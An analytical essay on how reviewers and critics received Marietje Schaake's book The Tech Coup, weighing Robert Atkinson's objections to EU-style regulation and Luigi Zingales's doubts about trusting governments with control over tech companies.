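# Reception and criticism of Marietje Schaake's The Tech Coup

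## What the book argues and what reviewers praised

Marietje Schaake's *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley* argues that technology companies have taken over decisions that belong to elected governments, and that governments helped them do it. Schaake is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford University. Princeton University Press published the book in September 2024, six weeks before the US presidential election. Most reviewers welcomed it. Critics doubted European-style regulation, doubted that governments would use greater power well, or objected to the word "coup".

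Schaake served in the European Parliament for a Dutch liberal party from 2009 to 2019. She was first elected in the summer of the Green Movement, the mass protests that followed Iran's presidential election. She told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting the Tech Coup*, that the protests marked the peak of hope about what technology would do for democracy. The technology that helped protesters be heard also let the state hack their devices and spy on them. Schaake saw Middle Eastern regimes suppress dissent with surveillance tools from Europe, and she spent a decade campaigning against the trade. Princeton University Press lists her as international policy director at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and a fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). She also writes a monthly column for the *Financial Times*.

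### How governments lose power to companies

The "tech coup" is Schaake's name for the gradual shift of power from democratic institutions to technology companies, partly through governments' own outsourcing. The term also covers companies outside what people usually call Big Tech. In Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024), an interview that her own institute published, she pointed to two that sell capabilities that used to belong to states: NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware lets any buyer with enough money break into other people's devices, and Clearview, which sells facial recognition software.

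Schaake begins with governments' choice to take a hands-off approach to technology companies. According to Melanie Kolbe-Guyot's *Book Review*, a long, chapter-by-chapter appraisal for the Center for Digital Trust at the Swiss technical university EPFL, Schaake dates this approach in Washington to the mid-1990s and finds it under both Republican and Democratic presidents. Companies said that regulation would stifle innovation while withholding the information outsiders needed to check that claim, and lawmakers let them write many of their own rules.

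Governments also now rely on private firms for cybersecurity, data analysis and facial recognition, often because the firms say they can do the job more efficiently. A department that outsources a task for long enough loses the people who knew how to do it, and can then no longer judge the contractor's work. Schaake's clearest case is cybersecurity, where the systems are proprietary, so companies see attacks from the inside and often work out who was behind them before governments do. When defences fail, each side can blame the other, because companies think national security is the state's duty, while agencies count on the companies to secure the software.

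Schaake argues that governments lose oversight as well as expertise when they outsource, because the laws that bind public bodies do not bind their contractors. She gave Stanford HAI three examples. In many places the police are not allowed to hack a suspect's phone, so they hire a company to do it. American state and local governments are barred from discriminating between citizens on sensitive grounds, but the software they buy often does. Journalists can request government records under freedom of information law, but a contractor that holds the records may have kept them badly or may refuse to release them for commercial reasons.

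Schaake fears that this process ends with companies making decisions about war, civil liberties and elections that voters never authorized them to make. The book's best-known example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Schaake objects that Musk could decide who in Ukraine had a connection. Kolbe-Guyot explains that one company could switch off a service an army depends on, and soldiers could die, without any democratic process behind the decision. The example shows how a private owner can gain a veto over a military operation, but it is better evidence of dependence than of outsourcing, since Ukraine had no comparable satellite network of its own to give away.

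Her data centre example is in some ways more telling because the governments involved are so small. Companies that want to build in a town often bid under another name, so residents and councillors do not know they are dealing with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consultants then describe the economic benefits and say little about the electricity. Schaake told Stanford HAI about Dutch cases in which part-time city councillors had to rule on "hyperscale" data centres while facing the lawyers, accountants and PR firms of billion-dollar companies. She wants standard disclosure of who is behind a project and how much energy it will use. Bob on Books' *The Tech Coup*, an Ohio reader's blog review of the paperback, opens with the more than 150 data centres built on farmland in the centre of the state. The reviewer thinks most residents noticed only when they learned that the boom would more than double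 demand on the power grid. This account involves public inattention more than false names, though the practical result is much the same.

In two further chapters, Schaake examines why governments have not taken the power back. One covers lobbying and framing. Companies cast themselves as heroes and regulators as villains, and set up their own oversight boards, which Schaake dismisses as "ethics washing". The other compares four jurisdictions. China asserted control over its technology companies and built a surveillance state with their help. India built public digital infrastructure while its democracy eroded. The United States acts mainly when it sees a threat to national security, as with TikTok. The European Union has written the most rules but struggles to enforce them. These rules include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for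 online platforms.

Schaake is less enthusiastic about EU regulation than her career might suggest. She told Hendrix that the EU's laws were steps in the right direction but patchy, and that very few of them dealt directly with the question of power. Antitrust cases or more liability (legal responsibility for harm after it happens) might help democracy indirectly by weakening the companies, but she would rather address the problem directly.

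### The remedies

The final chapter, "Prioritizing the Public", contains her proposals. Schaake admits at the outset that some of them may not be feasible. The main ones, in Kolbe-Guyot's detailed inventory, are these:

- Regulators would apply the precautionary principle, the rule that a product whose harms are not well understood should be studied before it is released. Companies would have to identify under-researched technologies themselves, an expert board would decide which products the rule covers, and academic researchers would get access to test them.
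- Governments would ban the import and export of commercial spyware and outlaw data brokerage, the trade in people's personal information.
- Facial recognition systems would face strict limits on their use of personal data. Only licensed organisations could mint cryptocurrencies.
- A "public accountability extension" would make the transparency and accountability laws that bind government also bind companies doing government's work. It would cover official messages on private apps too.
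- Public bodies would demand transparency and accountability from software vendors as part of procurement, and would rebuild their own technical expertise.
- Governments would create a public stack, meaning digital infrastructure that serves the public interest as an alternative to commercial services.

Extending accountability to contractors fits the diagnosis best. If power is lost through contracts, a law that covers the contractor prevents that loss, whether the contractor is Microsoft or a firm of twenty people. Applying the precautionary principle is more ambitious. The principle already exists in EU law, but Schaake told Stanford HAI that the authorities had not invoked it for AI, partly because of the push to use AI and partly because the EU had passed a separate AI law. She also wants parliaments to have an independent technology service, much as they have lawyers to help with drafting,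 so that members need not rely on lobbyists to explain how technology works.

### The praise

Schaake's publisher quotes reviews from *Nature*, *Science*, the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. Publishers choose favorable lines, so these extracts show what the reviewers liked but not what else they thought. Reviews that readers can check in full are better evidence, and some of those include reservations.

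Reviewers most often praised Schaake's diagnosis. Kolbe-Guyot, who also criticizes the book's structure and concepts, thought that Schaake had gone beyond the usual list of scandals to show a system at work. She believes it is the first book to show how far corporate interests have already captured the state. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, for which Schaake also writes, agreed with her that the shift of power must stop: "We are citizens, not only consumers." Bryan Gardiner reviewed the book for *MIT Technology Review* in December 2024 together with Rob Lalka's *The Venture Alchemists*. Freeman News (2024), from Lalka's business school at Tulane University, describes that book as a history of how founders and investors such as Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Page turned wealth into power. The two books fit together well because Schaake writes about the governments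 that lost this power.

Some of the praise simplifies Schaake's argument. Kalpana Shankar (2024), reviewing *The Tech Coup* in *Science*, called her stance simple and clearly expressed, and summarized it as the view that the giants of Silicon Valley have become too big to fail and therefore too big to regulate. That is part of the argument, but NSO Group is not too big to fail, and neither a spyware ban nor an accountability extension depends on a company's size. A reader who knew the book only from Shankar's summary might expect a call to break up monopolies. Oluwakemisola Adeusi's *Unelected Digital Sovereigns?* lists antitrust break-ups among Schaake's solutions, but Kolbe-Guyot's long list of the final chapter's proposals does not include them, and Schaake herself described antitrust as an indirect route.

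Schaake's years as a legislator impressed almost every reviewer. Kirkus Reviews credits her with "hard-won experience and clear-minded intelligence". Peter Stojanovic, in *Book review*, describes her as both an observer and a participant with privileged access. One example of that access in *The Tech Coup* is a story set on Necker Island, Richard Branson's private island in the Caribbean, where blockchain enthusiasts explained to her how their technology would empower the powerless. Adeusi, who, like Schaake, is at Stanford, finds the arguments more credible because she has drafted laws and negotiated with the companies. Adeusi also lists her advisory work for the United Nations, the European Commission and President Macron of France, but wrongly describes Margrethe Vestager, whom Schaake advised, as the Commission's president. Kolbe-Guyot values Schaake's perspective because American technologists,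 academics and journalists write most books of this kind.

That background may also explain why Schaake is so hard on politicians. Kolbe-Guyot appreciated that the book holds elected leaders in the US and Europe complicit, through wilful negligence or incompetence. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, another Stanford publication, reports Schaake's argument that lawmakers go easy on technology companies because they want to use the same tools to spy on citizens, and because those companies may offer them jobs later. This criticism of politicians is one of the better things about the book. Governments signed many of the contracts willingly, so a story of innocent governments falling victim to greedy companies would have been much less believable.

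Reviewers also praised the book's storytelling. It opens with Ali, an Iranian protester who fled to Turkey after his arrest in the Green Movement, and closes with Mahsa Amini, whose death in Iranian police custody in 2022 set off new protests. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who once led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, wrote in *Nature* that Schaake "deftly tells sobering stories" and called the book "both evidence-based and instructional". Shankar found it engaging, and Adeusi liked the accessible language and the case studies. Even Robert Atkinson, a technology policy analyst, granted it "a vibrant narrative" in a hostile review for the New York Journal of Books, though only for readers who already distrust the industry.

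Reviewers liked the remedies but were a little more guarded about them. Kolbe-Guyot thought them realistic because many already exist in other industries or regions, and called the chapter one of the most detailed and thought-out she had read in a while. Sarah Frier in the *New York Times* said that Schaake "provides a road map" for governments that want to prevent harm. Kirkus Reviews found only "some useful suggestions" and noted that none of the problems has an easy solution. In *Forbes*, Mike O'Sullivan called the proposals sensible but said that Donald Trump would probably do the opposite, a remark the publisher kept when quoting the review.

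The most interesting favourable review is Rajiv Pant's *The Tech Coup*, published on his own website. Pant has run technology at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and says he has often favoured minimal regulation and argued for letting the industry regulate itself. He nevertheless thought Schaake made a strong case for government oversight, citing her treatment of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested millions of Facebook users' data for political campaigns. His concession carries less weight because he calls Schaake a friend, belongs to the same World Economic Forum alumni network, and illustrates the review with a photograph of the two of them at her book launch.

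He disagrees with her on one point, calling her position on cryptocurrencies "more restrictive than necessary". He does not elaborate, but he may mean that a ban on every coin not minted by a licensed organisation would go well beyond the financial oversight the proposal is meant to secure. Read literally, it would cover Bitcoin, which has no issuer that could apply for a licence.

### Endorsements and prizes

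Publishers request cover endorsements before a book comes out and print only favorable ones, so they are a different kind of evidence from reviews. Princeton University Press collected five, from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (a Stanford colleague), the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden. These endorsements show that prominent people in the field take Schaake seriously, but they offer little evidence of how the book fared with readers who had no reason to be kind. The same caution applies to several quotes the publisher lists under "Reviews" that come from podcasts, including one that had Schaake as a guest.

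The book's honours should also be discounted somewhat. The publisher advertises a *Financial Times* Best Book of the Year listing in economics. Martin Wolf made that selection, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Best books of 2024* (2024), which celebrates another title on the list, so the listing is probably not independent of his favourable review. The Axiom Business Book Awards (2025) gave the book a silver medal in "Business Intelligence - Future Trends", behind Lalka's *The Venture Alchemists*. Sales copy at the distributor Ingram Academic wrongly lists the medal under "Business Ethics", where a different book won silver. Axiom had a little over 200 entrants that year and awarded more than 100 medals.

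Scholars would give more weight to a place on the list of Outstanding Academic Titles from *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries. The bookseller The Nile says the book made the list. The American Library Association (2025) reported that that year's list included 343 books and digital resources from 103 publishers, but only subscribers can see the full list, so the bookseller's description is the only public support for the claim.

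## Robert Atkinson's case against European-style regulation

Atkinson argues that *The Tech Coup* is too European. In his view, Schaake wants other democracies to copy the EU and hardly considers the downsides. His review came out in October 2024, a month after the book. He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), and he discloses early in the review that this "pro-technology think tank" takes money from many of the companies Schaake attacks. Later, while defending TikTok, he mentions that he sits on its content advisory council. Those interests are a good reason to treat his factual claims with caution, but most of his arguments can be judged without trusting him.

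Atkinson opens with the theory that people on the left, fearing a Trump victory, chose to blame Silicon Valley rather than the Democratic Party. This doesn't fit Schaake very well, since she began criticizing the industry over surveillance exports, years before Trump entered the White House.

### American speech, European rules

Atkinson says the United States has a tradition of free speech and Europe does not. In his account, Schaake complains that Facebook is above the law because nobody has forced it to remove objectionable content. He replies that Facebook is obeying the law. Platforms take down illegal material such as child pornography. Section 230, a 1996 provision, shields them from most liability for what their users post, so they can leave lawful posts up.

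Atkinson's point about Section 230 is one of his better ones. Congress passed the law, so a company that relies on it has not taken a decision away from an elected government. Schaake could answer that lawmakers let the industry write too many of its own rules, but that would be mainly a complaint about Congress.

Atkinson is less careful about Europe. He asks whether Americans want an "EU and UK world" in which governments criminalize legal but objectionable speech, and says many people in Britain are in jail for lawful posts about immigration. He presumably means posts that would have been legal in America, since a post that a British court can jail someone for is not legal in Britain. Britain left the EU in 2020, so British convictions are poor evidence about the EU laws that Schaake defends.

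Atkinson does not show that the book proposes censorship. He quotes Schaake's statement that governments "must regain control over our society's technological capabilities" and interprets it as a demand to censor speech that governments dislike. But her examples of those capabilities include spyware, satellites and facial recognition, and none of the main proposals in her final chapter would tell a platform which lawful posts to delete. Atkinson also asks in what world the EU gets to decide what Americans can't see online. If EU rules did limit what Americans see, it would most likely be because a company, not the EU, chose to apply one policy worldwide to save money.

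Schaake has answered the censorship charge in interviews, though in general terms and without naming Atkinson. Her fullest answer is in a Brookings Institution podcast, Radsch and Schaake's *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (2025). She said that the Digital Services Act does not dictate what people may say, and only requires platforms to stop the spread of speech that is already illegal. She added that platforms must also act in extreme situations, such as when disinformation substantially harms public health or foreign interference threatens an election.

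Those two statements are hard to reconcile. A lot of disinformation is lawful, and somebody has to decide when a false claim about a vaccine has become dangerous enough. An earlier interview suggests how she might reconcile them. She told Albergotti (2024), in *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, that she was less concerned with silencing speech than with the algorithmic settings that make such content spread. Her example was a search for measles on Amazon, where the first result was a children's book celebrating the disease. On this view, a platform could keep selling the book but stop putting it at the top. That is far milder than the censorship Atkinson has in mind, but it would still give officials some influence over how many people see a lawful opinion, and I think that part of his objection holds.

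Schaake also makes the charge against the United States, telling Radsch that the Trump administration called itself pro-free speech while detaining students over critical op-eds and pushing talk show hosts off the air. She argued that European restrictions are at least explicit and written into law, while American ones work through pressure and intimidation. That is an advantage, because a written rule is easier to challenge in court than a threatening phone call. But the administration's conduct doesn't show that the EU's rule on disinformation is a good one.

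### The factual objections

Atkinson also accuses Schaake of getting facts wrong or leaving out inconvenient ones. He cites few sources himself, and some of his corrections, if true, would weaken her case much more than others.

Schaake blames Nokia for selling Iranian phone companies equipment that let the state monitor calls and texts. Atkinson replies that the EU and the US require the same technology in their own phone systems, and that Iran would otherwise have bought from China and the West would have lost jobs. His comparison with Western networks doesn't account for which government is doing the monitoring. Speaking about state control of technology generally, Schaake told Radsch that a critic of the government faces very different consequences in an authoritarian state than in an EU country with a charter of fundamental rights.

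Atkinson's argument about China is harder to dismiss, because a European refusal would not have protected any protesters if Iran could have bought equally good equipment elsewhere. But he offers no evidence that the Chinese equipment was as good, and the same reasoning would excuse selling almost anything to almost anyone. The case does show a difficulty with Schaake's proposed ban on spyware exports. Governments could ban exports of a product like Pegasus fairly easily, but it is much harder to ban exports of a feature that they require in every phone network at home.

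Atkinson says Schaake faults companies for not using end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. He points out that WhatsApp already uses it, and that European and American governments want companies to stop. If he describes the book fairly, this omission is awkward for Schaake, because these governments want more control over technology for bad reasons. Luigi Zingales has a related worry about governments, and Schaake acknowledges the danger. She told Albergotti that governments reasserting themselves need checks too, since "we've seen the worst instincts with governments and technology."

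Atkinson next objects that Schaake implies, without data, that platforms do virtually no content moderation. He says the major platforms spend billions on it and took down almost six billion posts in the second half of 2020 alone. He gives no source for either figure, and a count of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the posts were spam or how much harmful material stayed up. He is also answering a claim that Schaake doesn't make in her interviews. She told Radsch that Mark Zuckerberg was already "essentially the minister of truth", and told Albergotti that companies have too much discretion over what people see while academics and journalists cannot look inside. If a few companies did remove almost six billion posts in six months, that strengthens her complaint about unaccountable power.

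His defence of TikTok has the same problem. Schaake wrote that "little has been heard of the council" since TikTok set it up. Atkinson, who is a member, replies that the company takes the council's advice very seriously and has acted on its recommendations "many, many times". He may well be right, and Schaake could have asked him. But he doesn't describe any of the recommendations, so readers have to take the word of an adviser about the company he advises. Even if the council is useful to TikTok, it may give the public no way to hold the company to account.

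Atkinson's most important correction concerns facial recognition. Schaake cites two MIT researchers who found errors in the technology. Atkinson says they tested facial analysis, which guesses something about a person, such as age, from a photograph. Facial recognition matches a face to an identity, so errors in facial analysis are not evidence of errors in facial recognition. He adds that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, many companies now sell facial recognition with no statistical bias.

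In a 2026 interview with the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Carducci's *From currency to defence, from rights to politics*, Schaake again gave the failure of facial recognition systems to recognize black people as an example of discrimination. If Atkinson is right about the study, she needs better evidence for this. But his claim covers only "many companies", so other companies' products may still be biased, and a police force might buy one of those. Her proposed limits on the technology don't depend on the errors, because a system that recognizes everyone equally well is more useful for mass surveillance than one that makes mistakes.

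Atkinson's smallest objection is to Schaake's account of a committee hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Zuckerberg how Facebook made money without charging its users, and Zuckerberg answered that it sold ads. Atkinson says Schaake twists the exchange to make Hatch look foolish, and that Hatch knew the answer and was offering a "softball" so that Zuckerberg could defend targeted advertising. Atkinson gives no evidence of what Hatch intended. If Atkinson is right, the exchange would support Schaake's argument, because it would show a senator helping a witness he was supposed to be questioning.

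### What the rules cost

Atkinson's economic argument deserves more attention than his corrections. He says Schaake simply denies that more regulation would limit innovation, and fails to cite "multiple studies from European academics" that found the GDPR harmed tech start-ups. He doesn't name the studies either, but the concern has some support. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, cites 2023 research by Johnson as evidence that the GDPR reduced investment in digital services in the EU and helped concentrate user data in big technology firms at the expense of smaller ones.

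The finding on investment supports Atkinson. The finding on concentration is a bigger problem for Schaake, because a law that leaves the largest companies with a bigger share of the data adds to the power she wants to reduce. It is also slightly awkward for Atkinson, who attacks the law on behalf of start-ups, because the law may have given some of the companies that fund his think tank an advantage over their rivals.

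Still, lower investment doesn't by itself show that the law did more harm than good. Investors may have avoided some companies because those companies planned to trade in personal information, which the law was supposed to make harder. Schaake wants to outlaw data brokerage altogether, so she would presumably count some of those losses as a success. She would have a harder time justifying the loss of a start-up that didn't want to sell personal data but couldn't afford the legal costs of complying.

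Poor enforcement may account for part of the problem. Tech Policy Press describes the GDPR as suffering from lax enforcement and over-complicated rules, and reports a perception that Big Tech used it to gain an advantage over smaller competitors. That perception is weaker evidence than Johnson's research. But if this diagnosis is right, simpler rules and better-funded regulators would help small companies without requiring Europe to give up on privacy law.

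Atkinson also thinks Schaake contradicts herself. She writes that companies sometimes feel the EU market is "simply not worth the burden of complying with EU laws", and then, he says, proposes legislation that would force them to stay even if they lost money. He asks sarcastically why such greedy companies would ever leave. The implied argument is sound, because a company that wants profit and still leaves must expect the rules to cost more than the market is worth.

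The company bears that cost, and society may still benefit, as it would if a spyware seller left. The proposal to make companies stay is much harder to defend. It would keep Europe tied to the foreign suppliers Schaake wants it to depend on less, and governments would be ordering companies to run services at a loss. The position she took with Radsch in 2025 is more sensible because it leaves companies free to go. She said that anyone who wants to do business in Europe has to obey the law, whether they sell toys or AI.

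Atkinson is less persuasive on advertising. Schaake objects that advertisers are the platforms' main client, and he asks whether she would say the same of free radio and local newspapers. A radio station doesn't build a profile of each listener, so the comparison doesn't address what worries privacy campaigners. He also mocks her public stack as a plan for every country to have its own social media companies, adding "presumably" to show that he is guessing at the details. A state-run social network would threaten free speech, but governments can fund alternatives without running them.

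### Schaake's defence and its limits

Schaake told Albergotti that many Americans think Europeans regulate technology to go after American companies. She attributes the laws to Europe's history of abuse by governments as well as companies. The Nazis used personal information against people, above all Jews, and some of her colleagues in the European Parliament had grown up in the Soviet bloc, where the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had profiled activists and journalists. This history is hard to reconcile with Atkinson's picture of Europeans as relaxed about state power. It is a good answer to the suspicion of protectionism, but it doesn't show whether a particular clause of the GDPR is worth what it costs a small company.

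Schaake has been more open about the drawbacks of regulation than Atkinson's account of the book would suggest. In early 2025 she told Rosen, in *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump*, that she would love to hear political leaders admit that "sometimes regulation must curb innovation" to protect civil liberties, national security and the rule of law. She said an innovative economy serves people but is not a government's end goal. This is a better defence than denying that regulation can curb innovation, because it invites an argument about which innovations are worth giving up. But the precautionary principle would also delay some useful products, and she would have to show that the harm it prevents outweighs the loss from those delays.

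By 2026 Schaake was less careful. She told Carducci that the claim that regulation hinders innovation is "a caricature", and pointed to electric cars and healthcare as fields where rules had produced new ideas. She added that digital platforms exist thanks to rules that limit their responsibility. This last example weakens her case, because a rule like Section 230 helped platforms grow by sparing them lawsuits, which is close to what Atkinson wants from government. It doesn't show that adding duties has the same effect.

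Schaake also criticizes the EU's record, though Atkinson's review gives little sign of this. She told Rosen that regulation alone can't solve the harms, that people often overlook enforcement, and that governments should also use investment and public procurement. She told Carducci that EU rules had generally been too weak and too reactive, and that large companies treat fines as a business expense. She made an exception for the Digital Services Act because it requires some transparency about algorithms. She and Atkinson therefore agree that European regulation has disappointed, but they draw opposite conclusions. Her argument would be more convincing if she could point to a strictly enforced law that had shifted power away from the companies, but she doesn't in these interviews.

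Political pressure makes such an example harder to find. Schaake told Radsch that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had urged one of her commissioners not to talk about a competition case against Google. She said American pressure had made it unclear how strictly Europe would enforce its laws, and that laws lose credibility when nobody knows whether the authorities will apply them.

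Two US-based academics had a chance to challenge Schaake on these points in May 2026, in Klonick, Frazier and Schaake's *Scaling Laws* (2026), a Lawfare podcast. Kate Klonick is a law professor who has studied the Digital Services Act in Europe, and Kevin Frazier works on AI and innovation at the University of Texas and the Abundance Institute. Lawfare's summary describes Schaake's thesis, including her warning that a "rule of code" is replacing the rule of law, but doesn't include any objections from the hosts.

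### The EU's plans to simplify its rules

The EU has started to loosen some of the rules that Atkinson complained about. In September 2024 the former central banker Mario Draghi published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness, and the European Commission took up the issue. In April 2025, seven months before the Commission published its proposals, Schaake and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute objected in Social Europe's *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* that simplifying laws such as the GDPR was more likely to help entrenched tech giants than start-ups.

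Those proposals, the Digital Omnibus, came in two parts. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the part on AI is now law. It mainly postpones duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

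The part that would amend the GDPR is still in negotiation. The Commission proposed that companies report a data breach to regulators only when it is likely to pose a high risk, and within 96 hours instead of 72. It also proposed to confirm that AI developers can train on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The most disputed change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person it relates to.

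Of these changes, lighter reporting duties would most help small firms without legal departments, the kind Atkinson worries about. Freer use of data for AI would most help the companies that already hold the most data, so Schaake and von Thun's prediction looks sound for that change.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they rejected the narrower definition of personal data, and final talks had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position. A month later, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies was still appealing to legislators not to weaken data protection, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French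 human rights league LDH.

The Commission estimated that the changes would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It thereby admitted that the rules are expensive to follow, which supports Atkinson's case, but it was forecasting savings on paperwork, not measuring lost start-ups. A broader "digital fitness check" of the rules' cumulative effect, which the Jacques Delors Centre expects in the first quarter of 2027, could provide better evidence on his charge than he or Schaake has offered so far.

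## Luigi Zingales and Bethany McLean on trusting governments with control

Unlike Atkinson, Luigi Zingales and Bethany McLean accept most of Schaake's diagnosis, so their doubts about her remedies are harder to dismiss as hostility. Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, and McLean, a business journalist, host Capitalisn't, a podcast about what works in capitalism and what doesn't. Schaake appeared on the episode *Can Democracy Coexist With Big Tech?* two days after her book came out. Zingales agreed with her that lobbyists have abused the claim that regulation kills innovation, but he was much less sure that a government strong enough to control the companies would be safer than the companies themselves.

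### State power

Zingales's first example, the Pegasus spyware, came from Schaake's own side of the argument. He said Pegasus is dangerous because governments use it, and governments, unlike companies, can imprison people. He agreed that states should regulate its sale, especially to dictatorships. But a government that controls Big Tech also controls its data. He thought China showed how powerful that makes a government, though officials in democracies break the rules too.

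Schaake replied that she doesn't want to hand all the power to governments and trust that the outcome will be good. She said regulation can restrain governments as well as companies, as data protection law does.

That is true of several of her proposals. The accountability extension would stop police from getting round a ban on hacking by hiring a hacker. In Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…* she praised the US government's decision to stop using commercial spyware, which took a tool away from the state. But she admitted to the journalist Gideon Lichfield, in Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*, that this was easy for the US because it can develop its own hacking tools. The decision therefore limits what American agencies buy more than what they do. The EU export law she worked on has a similar gap. It restricts sales to known human rights violators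 but leaves European governments free to use spyware at home.

Other proposals would give governments more power. Lichfield pointed out that cryptocurrency has helped activists under authoritarian governments collect donations, and asked who decides that a technology is too harmful to exist. Schaake said any democratic government could legitimately make that decision. Her answer doesn't address Zingales's objection that democratic governments abuse their power.

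American politics soon strengthened his objection. By October 2025 Schaake was criticizing Donald Trump to Radsch, saying that he had personally taken stakes in companies and forced a sale to a friend. But if Congress had given the White House more control over technology companies in September 2024, Trump would have inherited it when he took office four months later.

Zingales saw the same problem in his own suggestion to make companies share data with public agencies, so that researchers could check how the companies' products affect people. It would put Google's and Facebook's data in government hands. Schaake answered that companies raise privacy when it suits them, and that nobody relies on a car maker's word that its airbags are safe. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't address his worry about the government holding the data. Letting approved researchers study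 the data on the company's own systems would avoid giving the government a copy, though somebody would still have to approve the researchers.

### Liability and Section 230

Zingales would prefer to rely on liability, which he regards as part of the rule of law, like property rights, rather than as regulation. He asked Schaake why she hadn't made Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, the centrepiece of her book.

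He cited the case of Fox News and Dominion as evidence that liability works. After the 2020 election, Fox broadcast false claims that voting machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had rigged the result against Trump. Dominion sued for defamation, and Fox settled for $787.5 million in April 2023, as the trial was about to start. If the same claims had appeared only in Facebook posts, Dominion could have sued the people who wrote them, but Section 230 would almost certainly have protected Facebook.

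The Dominion case is a good argument for liability when a lie is about somebody in particular. Dominion was an obvious victim and could afford lawyers. A false post about the measles vaccine defames nobody, so nobody can sue for defamation over it.

Schaake said that the American debate about speech had got stuck, partly because of the First Amendment, and that liability for speech was only one of many approaches. She preferred to look at discrimination and at how governments buy technology. That is a good enough reason not to build the book around Section 230, because reforming it would do nothing about spyware or cybersecurity contracts, but it leaves unclear what she would do with the law. She was more forthcoming with Lichfield, who noticed that she takes no position in the book on repealing or rewriting it. She told him it made sense to rewrite it, with lighter duties for small or non-profit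 sites, so that Wikipedia would not face the same obligations as Facebook.

Zingales said that a government that decides which speech is acceptable might decide that defending a free Palestine is not. He argued that even a perfect democracy lets the majority overrule the minority, and he thinks liability protects individual rights better. Schaake replied that companies already decide what people can say about Gaza, under terms that change all the time. She was happy to explore liability, but presumed that somebody would have to make public rules about when a company is liable.

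She is right that liability doesn't avoid majority decisions, since Congress wrote Section 230 and would have to change it. Zingales's argument has another problem, which she didn't raise. A platform liable for its users' unlawful posts would have a reason to delete anything risky, and unpopular political opinions would be among the first things it deleted. That is one reason libertarians defend the law. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation*, calls it a cornerstone of online speech. Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, argues instead that the liability shield is harming children and democracy and that Congress must repeal it.

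Schaake also told Zingales that this avenue hadn't been very fruitful, but events have favoured Zingales on this point. A Los Angeles jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta argued that Section 230 should void the verdict because the young woman who sued was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. The judge let the verdict stand against both Meta and Google, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July 2026. A month later, a federal appeals court allowed 2,400 similar lawsuits to go ahead but did not rule on Section 230, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026).

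These lawsuits are about the design of the product instead of any particular post, and they didn't need a new law. The law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat recommends roughly this approach. He thinks social media changes too fast for regulators to predict what new rules will do, so courts should first apply old ones, such as contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). But liability is slow. The woman in Los Angeles, who says she became addicted as a child, was an adult by the time a jury agreed with her.

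### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is meant to apply before anyone is harmed. It comes from the EU treaties, which have made it a basis of environmental policy since the 1990s. Schaake told Stanford HAI that a pause for research before AI models are released would be useful because their behaviour surprises even the engineers who build them.

In McKinsey's *Making tech work for us*, Schaake explained the precautionary principle using genetically modified crops. A modified crop may resist disease, but nobody knows what will happen to biodiversity if it spreads in the wild. She added that she wasn't suggesting "precautionary principle 101" for AI, only that regulators could learn from the concept. This is a good deal weaker than the proposal in her final chapter, where an expert board decides which products the principle covers.

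The Technology Liberation Front blog makes the usual objection to precaution, that it treats innovations as guilty until proven innocent. Zingales said nobody knows what modified crops or the new vaccines will do in 20 or 30 years, and asked whether Schaake would wait that long. He said the United States lets companies sell a product and holds them liable if something goes wrong, while Europe prefers precaution and has innovated much less as a result.

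Schaake replied that the question with a vaccine is who decides whether to release it. She wants the public to have more say in which risks to accept, and private companies to have less. Her example was Clearview, which scraped billions of faces from the internet. Companies like Facebook said this broke their rules, but those rules didn't bind Clearview, and the product was already out without the public having had a say.

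Vaccines are a poor example for Zingales. The Food and Drug Administration has to authorize a vaccine before it can be sold in the United States, and federal law protects vaccine makers from most lawsuits. This is nearly the reverse of the system he recommends, in which companies sell first and face lawsuits later. Rather than wait 30 years, regulators ask for trials, approve the vaccine if the results are good, and keep watching for side effects.

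Schaake's example of genetically modified crops supports her argument less well. European farmers still grow very few of them decades after the technology arrived, so a pause can turn into something close to a ban. She never told Zingales how much evidence would be enough to end a pause, so his question about waiting remains fair.

She has some public support for a pause. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, report a six-country survey in which citizens did not favour unchecked AI innovation. But people can tell a pollster that without giving anything up, and they may feel differently about a particular product they want.

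### Innovation and democracy

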